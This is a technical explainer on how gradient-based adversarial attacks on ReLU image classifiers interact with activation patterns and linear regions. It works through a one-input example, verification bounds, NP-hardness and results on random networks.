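# Searching for adversarial examples over the activation patterns of ReLU networks

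## ReLU networks, adversarial examples and activation patterns

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier labels wrongly even though it lies within a small allowed distance of a correctly classified one. Image classifiers are prone to these errors. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that altering each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record can change the label that a photograph classifier assigns. An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. Most attacks follow gradients, which measure how the network's output responds to tiny changes in the input. A network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) consists of linear pieces, each belonging to one on/off setting of its hidden neurons, so an attack can search over those settings as well as over inputs.

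### The network, layer by layer

A feedforward classifier turns an input x, for instance a list of pixel values, into one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The ReLU is the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. In a network with L hidden layers, write h⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input. Layer l then computes

g⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾,  h⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(g⁽ˡ⁾),  for l = 1, …, L,

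where the matrix W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the layer's weights, the vector b⁽ˡ⁾ holds its biases, and the ReLU acts on each entry separately. Every entry of g⁽ˡ⁾ is the pre-activation of one hidden neuron, and the matching entry of h⁽ˡ⁾ is that neuron's output. The last layer, number L + 1, has no ReLU, so the class scores are simply g⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾. Convolutional and residual networks and networks with max-pooling need more bookkeeping, but Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, point out that they too are continuous and piecewise linear.

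### Budget, margin and target

The attacker starts from a correctly classified input x₀ and may move to any x in a neighbourhood of it, usually a ball ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. The norm determines which changes the budget allows. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is its largest entry in absolute value, so every pixel may move by up to ε regardless of the others. In the ℓ2 norm, the size is the Euclidean length, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the rest. Croce and Hein set no budget in advance and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Such an attack also succeeds under a budget ε whenever the perturbation it finds is no larger than ε.

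The attacker tries to reduce the margin f(x), which is the score of the true class minus the score of one rival class. The margin is positive at x₀, and the attack succeeds once it falls below zero. For a fixed rival, the margin is itself a ReLU network with a single output. Its final layer is the true class's row of W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ minus the rival's row, with the biases subtracted in the same way. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats a classifier with many classes as a series of single-output problems, one for each rival.

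An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so it succeeds if the margin against any other class is negative. A targeted attack, in the strict sense, must make the network predict a particular class. A negative margin against that class is not enough, because a third class could still have the highest score. The target class must score higher than every other class, which gives K − 1 inequalities for K classes.

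### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by treating the network as if it were linear near x₀. Take a linear function w·x and an ℓ∞ budget ε. A perturbation η changes the function by w·η, and the largest increase comes from moving every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign: η = ε sgn(w). If there are n coordinates and the weights have average magnitude m, the increase is εmn. It grows with the number of inputs although no single input moves further than ε. For a neural network, the gradient of the training loss J takes the place of w:

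x = x₀ + ε sgn(∇J(x₀)).

This formula moves x₀ in a direction that increases the loss. An attacker who works with the margin f wants to decrease it, and so subtracts the step to get x = x₀ − ε sgn(∇f(x₀)).

No attack within the same ℓ∞ budget can do better than this one step on a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. The classifier's error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a maxout network, a non-linear model whose units are piecewise linear, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits.

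A single large step uses the gradient at x₀ as though it held across the whole neighbourhood. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sgn(∇J(xᵗ))),

with a minus sign in place of the plus when the attacker descends the margin. Here α is the step size, and Π returns the point to the allowed neighbourhood. For an ℓ∞ ball this just means resetting any coordinate that has drifted more than ε from its original value. The result can depend on where the steps begin, so Mądry and colleagues restart PGD from many random points in the ball. One run that ends at a negative margin is enough.

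### Two numbers that bracket robust accuracy

When PGD fails on an input, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or PGD may have missed one. Zhang and colleagues state that settling the question requires either a concrete allowed x with f(x) < 0 or a proof that f(x) ≥ 0 for every allowed x. Programs that attempt the proof are called verifiers. A typical verifier computes a lower bound on the minimum of f over the neighbourhood. If the bound is positive for every rival class, the input is safe. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the bound may be loose.

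The network's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly at every allowed x. Attacks give an upper bound, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that no attack breaks. Verifiers give a lower bound, which is the share they prove safe.

The gap between the upper bound on robust accuracy and the verified accuracy varies widely. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports an upper bound of 76.5% and a verified accuracy of 76% for one small MNIST network, which nearly determines the true value. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures are 65.0% and 51.5%, which leaves the robustness of 13.5% of inputs undetermined.

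Part of such a gap reflects the verifier rather than the network. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several verifiers on the same CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. PGD left 63.5% of the inputs unbroken. α-CROWN, an established verifier, proved 0.5% safe, and their own strongest method proved 49%. The PGD figure also depends on the attack, and a stronger attack can only lower it. The inputs that matter most here are the hard instances, which the strongest attacks tried cannot break and the verifier cannot prove safe. Zhang and colleagues built their attack for these instances, which may have adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

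### Activation patterns and linear regions

A hidden neuron is on when its pre-activation is positive and off when it is negative. The activation pattern of an input is the list of these states for all hidden neurons, which can be written as a vector z⁽ˡ⁾ of ones and zeros for each layer l. A linear region is the set of inputs that share one pattern.

With the pattern fixed, the ReLU stops being a non-linear function. It multiplies the pre-activation by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, use this to rewrite each layer with a diagonal matrix: h⁽ˡ⁾ = diag(z⁽ˡ⁾) g⁽ˡ⁾. Substituting the first layer into the second gives

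g⁽²⁾ = W⁽²⁾ diag(z⁽¹⁾) W⁽¹⁾ x + W⁽²⁾ diag(z⁽¹⁾) b⁽¹⁾ + b⁽²⁾,

a matrix times x plus a constant vector. Repeating the substitution up to the output yields

f(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ diag(z⁽ᴸ⁾) W⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ diag(z⁽¹⁾) W⁽¹⁾ x + c.

The constant c collects the biases, each multiplied by the weight and diagonal matrices of the layers after it. On a linear region the network is thus affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant, and its gradient is the product of matrices in front of x. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, stress that the gradient is therefore constant inside a region. It can change only where some neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero. The network has a kink at such a boundary between regions, and the gradient on one side may poorly predict how the network behaves on the other.

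Stopping the same substitution at hidden neuron j shows that, within the region, the neuron's pre-activation is also an affine function of the input, vⱼ·x + cⱼ. The pattern holds where this expression is at least zero for every neuron that is on and at most zero for every neuron that is off. Each neuron therefore contributes one linear inequality, so in a network with N hidden neurons, each region is a polytope defined by N inequalities, which is a convex body with flat faces, possibly unbounded. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves this for any depth, but cautions that the function can stay linear over an area larger than one pattern's polytope, because two neighbouring patterns can give the same affine function. This can happen, for instance, when the neuron that separates them has no influence on the output.

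Croce and Hein show that, within a single region, the smallest perturbation leading to a given rival class is the solution of a linear program for the ℓ∞ norm and of a convex quadratic program for the ℓ2 norm. Standard solvers handle both efficiently. Sometimes the region containing x₀ is enough to find the smallest perturbation overall. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) compares two distances from x₀. The first is the distance to the nearest face of its region, which is the smallest value of |vⱼ·x₀ + cⱼ| / ‖vⱼ‖ over all hidden neurons, with ‖vⱼ‖ taken in the dual norm (for an ℓ∞ budget, the sum of the absolute entries of vⱼ). The second is the distance at which the region's own affine function would bring the margin to zero. If the second distance is smaller, it is exactly the size of the smallest perturbation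 that changes the decision. If the first is smaller, the comparison shows only that no adversarial example lies closer than the face. Ordinary training produces small regions, so the first distance tends to be smaller. To get the exact answer for many test points, up to 99% on one of their datasets, Croce and colleagues had to train networks specially for large regions.

In practice, attacks leave the linear region that contains the original image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation behind FGSM and found that images and their FGSM adversarial examples lay in different linear regions. The networks were also markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM often works anyway, so its success cannot depend on the network being a single linear function between the two points.

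Checking every region would settle whether an adversarial example exists, if there were few enough regions. N neurons have 2ᴺ conceivable patterns. Yu and Gao equate the number of regions with the number of possible patterns. This is too strong if every combination of on and off counts as possible, because many combinations require contradictory conditions that no input can meet. Their own example, a network with three hidden neurons, has five regions rather than 2³ = 8. The number of regions still grows far too fast to enumerate them in networks of useful size.

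### A network with one input

A network small enough to work out by hand shows all of these objects at once. It has one input x, one hidden layer with three neurons, and the margin

f(x) = 0.5 − 0.2 ReLU(x + 1) + 0.6 ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(−x − 0.4).

We call the neurons a, b and c, in that order. The starting point is x₀ = 0 and the budget is ε = 1, so the attacker may choose any x in [−1, 1]. Neuron a is on throughout this interval except at x = −1, where its pre-activation is zero. Neuron b is on when x > 0.5, and neuron c is on when x < −0.4. Three of the eight on/off patterns therefore occur.

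| Inputs | Neurons on | Pattern (a, b, c) | Margin f(x) | Value at left end | Value at right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.4 | a and c | (1, 0, 1) | 0.7 + 0.8x | f(−1) = −0.1 | f(−0.4) = 0.38 |
| −0.4 to 0.5 | a | (1, 0, 0) | 0.3 − 0.2x | f(−0.4) = 0.38 | f(0.5) = 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | a and b | (1, 1, 0) | 0.4x | f(0.5) = 0.2 | f(1) = 0.4 |

The affine formula reproduces each row. The input weights are 1, 1 and −1, and the output weights are −0.2, 0.6 and −1. In the pattern (1, 0, 1), neuron b is inactive, so the slope is (−0.2)(1) + (−1)(−1) = 0.8 and the constant is 0.5 + (−0.2)(1) + (−1)(−0.4) = 0.7.

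The margin at x₀ = 0 is f(0) = 0.3, so the network classifies x₀ correctly. The margin is negative only where 0.7 + 0.8x < 0, so the adversarial inputs are exactly those in [−1, −0.875). They all lie in the leftmost region, while x₀ is in the middle one. The nearest face of the middle region is at −0.4, so the comparison of distances guarantees only that no adversarial input lies within 0.4 of x₀. This is less than half the distance from x₀ to the decision boundary at −0.875.

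The example also shows how a verifier can fail to certify a safe input. If the budget is reduced to 0.8, the lowest margin on [−0.8, 0.8] is f(−0.8) = 0.06, so no adversarial example exists. A crude verifier might bound each neuron separately, with the output of a at most 1.8, that of b at least 0, and that of c at most 0.4. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 0.36 − 0.4 = −0.26, which is negative and so can't rule out an adversarial example. The bound is this low because it combines the value of a at x = 0.8 with the value of c at x = −0.8, and no single input produces both.

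With the full budget of 1, adversarial inputs exist, and the attacker has to find one. The margin's slope at the starting point is −0.2, so a step that lowers the margin goes to the right, away from all the adversarial inputs.

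## How the input gradient changes from one linear region to the next

PGD starts at x = 0 and, with a step size of 0.2, moves to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. At x = 0.6 neuron b is on and the slope of the margin is 0.4 instead of −0.2, so the next step goes back to x = 0.4. The input then alternates between 0.4, where the margin is 0.22, and 0.6, where it is 0.24. With a smaller step size the input still alternates, but between closer points. For a step size of 0.03 these are 0.48 and 0.51, and the margin is 0.204 at both. However many steps PGD takes, the margin can't fall below 0.2, its value at x = 0.5. FGSM does worse because it uses the whole perturbation budget in one step and ends at x = 1, where the margin is 0.4, higher than the 0.3 at x = 0.

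If PGD instead starts to the left of −0.4, where the slope is 0.8, every step goes left until the input reaches −1, where the margin is −0.1. These starting points cover 0.6 of the interval's length of 2, so PGD from a uniformly random start succeeds with probability 30% at any step size up to 0.9. Restarts help because ten independent starts all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

### The jump at a boundary

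Inside a linear region, the gradient is the matrix product W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ diag(z⁽ᴸ⁾) W⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ diag(z⁽¹⁾) W⁽¹⁾. If the input crosses a boundary where neuron j in layer l switches on and every other neuron keeps its state, only the jth diagonal entry of diag(z⁽ˡ⁾) changes, from 0 to 1.

To the left of that diagonal matrix stands W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ diag(z⁽ᴸ⁾) ⋯ W⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾, a row with one number for each neuron of layer l. Its entry for neuron j is the downstream slope sⱼ, which is how fast the margin changes with the neuron's output while all later neurons keep their on/off state. To the right stands W⁽ˡ⁾ diag(z⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) ⋯ W⁽¹⁾. Its row for neuron j is vⱼ, the vector in the neuron's pre-activation vⱼ·x + cⱼ. Changing the diagonal entry from 0 to 1 adds the product of the two:

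∇f(j on) − ∇f(j off) = sⱼ vⱼ.

The boundary is the set where vⱼ·x + cⱼ = 0, so vⱼ is normal to it. The jump therefore changes only the gradient's component along the normal. The component along the boundary must stay the same because the network is continuous, so the two affine functions are equal everywhere on the face they share.

The formula also applies to the pre-activation of a deeper neuron, which is the output of a smaller ReLU network. When an earlier neuron switches, the deeper neuron's vector vⱼ can change, and its boundary then changes direction. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that for almost all weights such a boundary is a "bent hyperplane". It is flat within each region of the earlier layers and can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary. When a step crosses many boundaries, the total change in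 the gradient is the sum of the jumps, and the vectors in later jumps can depend on the earlier ones.

### Convex and concave kinks

When the input crosses the boundary along vⱼ, from the off side to the on side, the slope of the margin in that direction changes by sⱼ‖vⱼ‖, where ‖vⱼ‖ is the Euclidean length of vⱼ. If the downstream slope sⱼ is positive, the margin's slope rises and the kink is convex, and if sⱼ is negative, the margin's slope falls and the kink is concave. Crossing in the opposite direction gives the same classification.

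A convex kink can trap an attacker who is minimising the margin. This happens when the slope is negative before the boundary and positive after it, so steps from either side lead back to the boundary. Neuron b creates such a kink at x = 0.5. It has input weight 1 and downstream slope 0.6, so it raises the slope from −0.2 to 0.4. If the slope before the boundary had been −1, the same jump would have raised it only to −0.4, and PGD would have continued to the right.

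The margin cannot have a local minimum at a concave kink, but such a kink can separate starting points from which descent ends in different places. Neuron c, which has input weight −1 and downstream slope −1, creates one at x = −0.4. From left to right, the slope of the margin falls there from 0.8 to −0.2, so the margin has a local maximum of 0.38. Descent from the left of this point reaches the adversarial inputs, while descent from the right gets stuck at the local minimum at x = 0.5.

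When the input has many dimensions, one convex kink blocks progress only along its normal. The input zigzags across the boundary but can still drift along it. The margin has a local minimum only where no direction leads downhill. Unless the gradient happens to vanish along some direction, such a point must lie on at least as many boundaries as the input has dimensions, counting the faces of the allowed neighbourhood as boundaries. Tong and colleagues illustrate the zigzag on a network with a two-dimensional input, where gradient steps cross back and forth between regions and all but one of the steps still improve the objective.

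PGD's sign step uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, so a jump changes the step only in those coordinates where sⱼvⱼ is large enough to flip the sign. Small jumps may leave the step unchanged.

### Yu and Gao's diagnosis

Yu and Gao describe three situations in which the input gradient misleads an optimiser that is maximising an objective. The signs reverse for an attacker who lowers the margin.

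One problem is overshooting, where a step runs past the next boundary. If α* is the distance to that boundary along the step, a longer step always gives a better value up to α*, but may not beyond it. In the one-input network, α* is 0.5 at the starting point, and FGSM's step of 1 ends on a piece that slopes the other way.

Another is the local optimum at a kink, where every moderate step returns to the same few regions. A large enough step can escape. With a step size of 1.5, PGD from x = 0 goes to 1, where the projection stops it, then to −0.5, beyond the ridge, and then to the adversarial input at −1. The escape depends on where the ridge and the edge of the budget happen to be. With any step size from 0.5 up to just below 1.4, PGD would have bounced between points to the right of the ridge. Yu and Gao likewise conclude that increasing the step size is never a robust solution.

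The last case is an input that lies exactly on a neuron's boundary. The usual gradient calculation treats the neuron as off and omits its contribution sⱼvⱼ, even though the direction that switches it on may be better. In the one-input network, this happens at the top of the ridge, x = −0.4, where neuron c has pre-activation zero. With c counted as off, the slope is −0.2 and PGD steps to the right. To the left, where c is on, the margin falls four times as fast and eventually becomes negative. The calculation computes the downstream slope of c but then multiplies it by c's state, which is 0.

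Yu and Gao expect this to happen often in large networks, because every step can bring the input near the boundaries of many neurons. However, being near a boundary is different from being on it. If the input is slightly on the off side of a neuron's boundary, the gradient is correct for the current region, and following it lowers the margin at first, but it contains no information about the neighbouring region. This weaker problem is the more common one, and it affects every neuron that is off, however far the input is from its boundary. Yu and Gao's remedy is to make the neurons' on/off states variables of the optimisation.

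The ReLU is continuous, since both of its pieces equal zero at zero, but its derivative jumps there from 0 to 1. Their explanation of the cause, which calls the ReLU "discontinuous and non-differentiable", is therefore wrong about continuity. A network built from continuous functions is itself continuous, so the margin cannot jump when an attack moves the input across a boundary. If a step overshoots a boundary by a distance d, and crosses no other, the overshoot moves the margin the wrong way by at most d times the slope on the far side. Very small steps therefore do little harm by overshooting, but they cannot get out of a trap, as the run that ended between 0.48 and 0.51 shows.

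### The derivative at exactly zero

The ReLU has no derivative at a pre-activation of exactly zero, so software must use a chosen number σ instead. Every σ from 0 to 1 is a subgradient, meaning the slope of a line that touches the ReLU's graph at zero and never rises above it. If one neuron j is at its boundary, the calculated gradient is ∇f(j off) + σ sⱼ vⱼ. The machine-learning libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all set σ to 0 (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021, *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*), which treats the neuron as off.

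At the trap, x = 0.5, the formula gives a slope of −0.2 + 0.6σ. Setting σ = 1/3 would make this slope zero and reveal that the point is a local minimum. The libraries instead use σ = 0, so they return −0.2, the same slope as at the starting point.

In exact arithmetic, an input or a set of weights almost never puts a neuron exactly at its boundary, but rounding on computers produces exact zeros. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random weight settings for a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and compared σ = 0 with σ = 1 over the whole of MNIST. In 32-bit arithmetic, the default in these libraries, the choice changed at least one gradient for 40% of the settings. In 16-bit arithmetic it did so for all of them, and in 64-bit arithmetic for none. Only a small share of the batches of images accounted for the differences. The percentages are for the weight gradients used in training,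 so they do not carry over to attacks, but exact zeros would affect input gradients in the same way.

### Why a small gradient is the wrong signal

Methods for escaping saddle points and poor local optima are often triggered by a small gradient. Perturbed gradient descent, for example, adds random noise to the current point when the gradient's length drops below a threshold. This makes sense for a smooth function, whose gradient shrinks steadily to zero as the optimiser approaches a stationary point.

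The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each region, so it does not shrink as the input approaches a kink. Tong and colleagues point out that local optima and saddle points lie on the boundaries between regions, so the size of the gradient does not reliably show how close the optimiser is to one. In the one-input network, the slope has size 0.2 everywhere between −0.4 and 0.5, whether the input has just left the ridge or is about to enter the trap. If noise were added whenever the gradient was smaller than 0.1, it would never be added, while a threshold of 0.3 would add it at the first step and at every later step from the middle region. Yu and Gao add no noise to the input in their own method for the same reason, since the noise would respond to how flat the current region is, whether or not a saddle point is near.

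Flat regions are a partial exception. If every ReLU in a layer is off, the margin is constant within the region and its gradient is exactly zero, so gradient steps have no direction to follow. A zero gradient still does not show whether the margin is low or high compared with neighbouring regions. Tong and colleagues' algorithm instead counts steps that bring only a small improvement, and after a set number of them it restarts from a perturbed copy of the best point found.

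### How many regions an attack can meet

How much trouble kinks cause depends partly on how many lie within the perturbation budget. In specially built networks, the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe one that uses 3n + 4 neurons to produce a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth. When they added random noise to its weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

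Ordinary networks have far fewer regions than the 2ᴺ conceivable activation patterns of N neurons. Hanin and Rolnick prove that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line segment grows in proportion to N. This is because a neuron adds a boundary between regions each time its pre-activation crosses zero along the segment, and a pre-activation with moderate slopes and a random bias rarely crosses zero more than a few times. They also counted regions exactly along lines through the origin and a random MNIST training image. The count started close to N, dipped early in training, rose again, and stayed within a small constant factor of N throughout.

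They also measured the Euclidean distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest region boundary, which was about 0.4/N to 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. For a network with 200 neurons, this is 0.002 to 0.0075. An FGSM step that changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25 has Euclidean length 7, roughly 900 to 3,500 times that distance. An attack on an ordinary network therefore leaves the region it starts in almost immediately.

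In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick extend the count from lines to the whole input space. For an input with n coordinates and a network with N neurons, their bound on the average number of regions per unit of volume is (TN)ⁿ/n!, where the constant T depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the biases. Depth affects the bound only through T. For a network with two inputs and 96 neurons, the formula suggests about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions in the plane, compared with 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, conceivable on/off patterns. Networks of this size had about that many regions at the start of training. Training them to memorize random labels, a task where extra regions should help, raised the number by no more than a small factor.

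"Few" is relative here. The bound applies only when the network has at least as many neurons as inputs. With fewer neurons, the bound is 2ᴺ again. Even when it applies, its exponent is the number of inputs. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) makes this point about image classifiers, which often have a thousand inputs or more. With 10,000 neurons, MNIST's 784 inputs and T = 1, the bound is still about 10¹²⁰⁵.

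For an attack, the number of linear regions near the starting image matters more than the total. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) defines a local measure, the average density of kinks around the data, and relates it to how much the network's output varies over the input space. It presents a link to adversarial robustness as a possibility to explore.

### Shattered gradients

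The number of kinks doesn't show how much the gradient changes at each one. A hundred small changes that cancel out would hardly affect an attack. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) examines how similar the gradients at different inputs are, and how this depends on depth. Its aim was to understand why deep networks are hard to train, and most of its measurements are on untrained networks with random weights.

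Their simplest experiment used networks with one input, one output and 200 neurons in each hidden layer. They calculated the input gradient at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring points had similar gradients, and the graph of the gradient looked like a random walk. The jump formula explains why. All the input weights in this network are 1, so the gradient is the sum of the output weights of the neurons that are on, and each crossing adds one more small random weight. With 24 hidden layers, the graph looked like white noise, in which the value at one point gives no information about the value at the next.

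Balduzzi and colleagues also derived how quickly the derivatives at two inputs lose similarity with depth. For a neuron with L layers between it and the output, the derivative of the output with respect to that neuron is a sum over all paths from the neuron to the output. A path is active if every neuron on it is on. Each active path contributes the product of its weights, and the other paths contribute zero. Because the weights are random and independent, different paths are uncorrelated, so the derivatives at two inputs are correlated only through the active paths they share. If each input turns on half the neurons in every layer and a quarter are on for both, then half of the neurons that are on for one input are also on for the other. The shared fraction of active paths therefore halves with each layer, and the correlation between the two derivatives is 1/2ᴸ.

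Residual networks lose similarity more slowly. They add each block's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the ReLUs. With batch normalisation, which rescales pre-activations using their average and spread over a batch of data, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. For a 100-layer residual network, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 if each block's own contribution is scaled down to a tenth, and 0.1 without the scaling. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this by computing input gradients at CIFAR-10 images in convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers. In plain networks, the gradients at different images soon became as unrelated as random noise as depth increased, while in residual networks visible structure remained at 50 layers.

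"The Shattered Gradients Problem" connected shattering with the exponential number of regions that deep networks can have. Hanin and Rolnick later found that the number of kinks along a line in ordinary networks grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, which makes this explanation unlikely for those networks. In the one-input experiment, the shallow network had 200 neurons and the 24-layer network had 4,800, so part of the contrast between the two graphs may come from more kinks per unit of length. The 1/2ᴸ result does not depend on the number of neurons in this way, but it concerns pairs of inputs whose activation patterns differ as much as if they were set by coin flips. Two points within a small perturbation budget of the same image may share much more of their pattern.

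Trained networks offer some more direct evidence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* splits a line between two inputs into its exact linear pieces, so the gradient can be averaged along the line exactly. For three CIFAR-10 networks, it compares this exact average, taken from a black image to each test image, with the usual estimate from gradients at sampled points. Feature attributions based on the estimate were off by 25–45%. Part of this error came from a crude averaging rule, since a better rule was more accurate with fewer samples. The paper also finds much less non-linearity around test images in networks trained with DiffAI, a method for making robustness provable. Balduzzi and colleagues also expected training to reduce shattering. Their measurements show how unreliable the gradient can become in a deep network before training, but not how fast it changes within the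 perturbation budget of a trained classifier.

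## When gradient attacks succeed anyway, and how they have been strengthened

Gradient attacks work on most networks despite the kinks. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that PGD needed a median of only three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet classifier. No known attack is fast on every ReLU network, and there probably is none, because finding adversarial examples is NP-hard in general. But a single gradient step provably works on networks with random weights. Networks trained to be robust don't closely resemble either the worst-case networks or the random ones.

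### A proof of worst-case hardness

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give fast algorithms for all of them. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause joins three different variables, or their negations, with "or".

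A compact version of the encoding turns 3-SAT directly into a search for an adversarial example. Let each input xᵢ lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true). These inputs form the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the starting point x₀ = (0.5, …, 0.5). A variable has the value xᵢ, and its negation has the value 1 − xᵢ. Writing u, v and w for the three values in a clause, define the margin

f(x) = −0.5 + Σᵢ [xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)] + Σ ReLU(1 − u − v − w),

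where the second sum runs over the clauses. Each square bracket equals the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. At a corner of the box, where every input is 0 or 1, the brackets vanish and each clause adds 0 if the corner satisfies it and 1 if not. A satisfying assignment therefore has margin −0.5.

If instead no assignment satisfies every clause, let D be the total distance moved in rounding any x to its nearest corner. That corner breaks some clause, so the clause's u, v and w are all 0 there and add up to at most D at x. The clause contributes at least 1 − D and the brackets contribute D, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause, even for a network with one hidden layer.

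A gradient attack on this network can get stuck at a corner that doesn't satisfy the formula. The neuron that computes ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) has a negative downstream slope, so it creates a concave kink at xᵢ = 0.5. These kinks divide the box into 2ⁿ cells, one around each corner. If a corner violates exactly one clause, its margin is 0.5, and by the same inequality no other point in its cell has a lower margin. Gradient descent that reaches such a corner has no downhill direction left, even if another corner satisfies every clause.

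The result is about the hardest networks, but typical ones can be much easier. Katz and colleagues ran their exact solver on prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each and found that it could skip many of the ReLUs during the search.

### Gradient steps on random networks

A linear function in many dimensions is easy to attack. Take f(x) = w·x, where w points in a random direction in d dimensions. A random direction is almost perpendicular to x, so |f(x)| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Moving along the gradient changes f by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so a perturbation of Euclidean length about ‖x‖/√d is enough to flip the sign. For an image with 784 pixels, that is about 1/28 of the image's length.

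*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves a similar result for deep ReLU networks that classify by the sign of a single output. The proof assumes independent Gaussian weights and layers that each have far fewer neurons than the one before. For any fixed non-zero input x, gradient flow flips the sign within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. This holds with probability approaching 1 as the dimensions grow. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, and gradient descent with sufficiently small steps also works.

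The proof allows the gradient to change direction. If the input is scaled so that ‖x‖ = √d, the output's size is at most √(ln d) with high probability. Each weight matrix maps its input into far fewer dimensions, so even after the ReLUs switch off many of its columns, the remaining columns still span the output space. This keeps the gradient's length above a constant throughout a ball whose radius is a multiple of √(ln d). A path that follows the gradient to shrink the output therefore reduces its size by at least that constant per unit of distance, and the output's sign flips before the path leaves the ball.

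They also ran a small experiment on networks trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, with no attempt to make the networks robust. The networks had two to eight layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. They scaled the images to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d = 1, and attacked 1,000 of them by gradient descent. For most images, the adversarial example was only a few units away. The networks met neither assumption of the theorem, because their weights were trained and their hidden layers had equal width.

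One gradient step is enough for random two-layer networks (one hidden layer and an output). Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) prove this in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* for hidden layers with more neurons than the input has coordinates. With k neurons and d input coordinates, the ReLU theorem requires k to be at least of order d log²d and less than exponential in a small power of d. Widths close to d and exponentially large widths remain open. The same proof would work with a direction that does not depend on the input, so one perturbation direction works for nearly all inputs.

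The proof shows that the gradient barely changes along the step, although the step crosses many kinks. A rough calculation with the jump formula shows why. In the network used in the proof, each neuron's jump sⱼvⱼ has length about 1/√k and a random sign. If ‖x‖ = √d, a step of length 1 changes a typical pre-activation by only 1/√d of its size. About one neuron in π√d switches, which is 1 in 88 for 784 inputs. Because the jumps point in random directions, their sum has length about √(1/88) ≈ 0.11. The gradient has length about 0.71, so it changes by roughly 15%, whatever the number of neurons.

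Balduzzi and colleagues' shattering result does not apply here, because the step switches only about 1% of the neurons.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extend the one-step result to any constant depth, without requiring the layers to shrink. They split the change in the gradient into one term per layer and show that all the terms are small. Each term contains that layer's switched neurons, multiplied by the weight matrices before and after it. If the number of layers instead increases as a power of the input dimension, the random network computes an almost constant function and adversarial examples become unlikely. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a one-step result for two-layer networks with a wider range of activation functions.

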